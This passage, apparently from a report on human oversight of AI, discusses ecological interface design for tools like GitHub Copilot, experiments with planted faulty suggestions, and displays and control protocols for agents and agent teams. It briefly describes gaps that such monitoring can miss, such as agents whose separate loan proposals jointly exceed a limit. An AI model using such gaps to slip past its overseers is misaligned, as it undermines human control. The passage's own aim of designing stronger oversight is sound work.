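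AI4REALNET has therefore built much of what the early stages of a cross-domain programme need, but it has not yet published a comparison of displays in any of its three domains.

### General-purpose models and teams of agents

All of this assumes a stable work domain. A general-purpose assistant might draft a loan contract, repair a database and plan a business trip in one day. Each job has its own purposes and limits, and nobody has time to interview experts and draw an abstraction hierarchy before each request.

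*Ironies of Generative AI* proposed in 2024 applying ecological interface design to generative AI systems, with the programming assistant GitHub Copilot as the main example. The paper recommends that Copilot take account of code outside the open file and show which sources it uses. The interface should also show how a suggestion affects the rest of the program, and offer suggestions at several levels, from an outline in plain steps to finished code. While the programmer is still planning, Copilot should hold back detailed code. The paper did not test these proposals, but it cites benefits of ecological displays in aviation, medicine and driving as support.

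It isn't clear that anyone has tested it since. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025) applies cognitive work analysis and a five-level means–ends hierarchy to how children use conversational agents in different settings. This is more relevant to the work model than to the display. Obolonkova's display is for a classifier, not a generative model.

Programming would be a good place to start because software has constraints that a computer can check. Researchers could give programmers a mix of sound suggestions and harmful ones that work where they are inserted but break another part of the program. One group would see the suggestions as usual, another would also see a plain list of the affected functions and failed tests, and a third would see the same information arranged by what each part of the program is for. The researchers could count how many harmful suggestions each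 group accepts and how many sound ones it rejects.

Most other uses are harder to score. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025) notes that people often use these systems for open-ended tasks that may have no agreed right answer. A strategy document, for example, can't be marked right or wrong as a loan recommendation can. Researchers can still plant clear faults, such as a plan that exceeds its budget, and check whether operators catch them. They can also have experts rate the rest of the work without knowing which display was used. However, planted faults don't test for poor judgement, and experts may disagree in their ratings.

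There are three ways to give such a system a work model, and each has a cost:

- **Restrict the use.** A bank can model lending and let a general-purpose agent work only there, with the tools and permissions that lending requires. The same agent would need a new validation before it handled payroll.
- **Show limits common to most uses.** Money spent, files deleted, messages sent and permissions used matter in nearly every job. A display of these can catch an agent that is about to delete customer records, but not one that offers an unaffordable loan.
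- **Have an AI draft a work model for each job.** This covers the most uses, but the model could share the agent's mistakes. If both overlook a legal duty, the display will show no conflict. Somebody would also have to check the work model each time.

Restricting the use is the only one of these that the staged programme can handle without major changes. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents that carry out grid studies. Its requirements include role-specific tools, an auditable record of each step, and expert validation in critical situations.

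Teams of agents add constraints that no agent can check alone. Suppose the bank can make another $1 million of high-risk loans before it reaches its ceiling, and three agents each propose $400,000 of them. Each proposal fits under the ceiling, but together they exceed it by $200,000. The officer needs to see the total of all pending proposals against the limit, because three separate displays would each show an acceptable plan.

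*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) describes several ways to control agents, including monitors inside an agent's system, protocols through which agents communicate, and interface controls, such as a button that interrupts an agent or a plan that the user can edit before the agent carries it out. The shared ceiling needs a protocol that reserves part of the remaining $1 million for each proposal as it arrives, and an interface that shows the officer how much is left.

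A trial of such a team should include faults that arise only when the agents' actions combine, including some that build up slowly. It should also vary the number of agents, since an officer who can follow three may lose track of thirty. If the bank later adds an agent with new tools, it should repeat the tests of any limit that the new agent's actions could affect.
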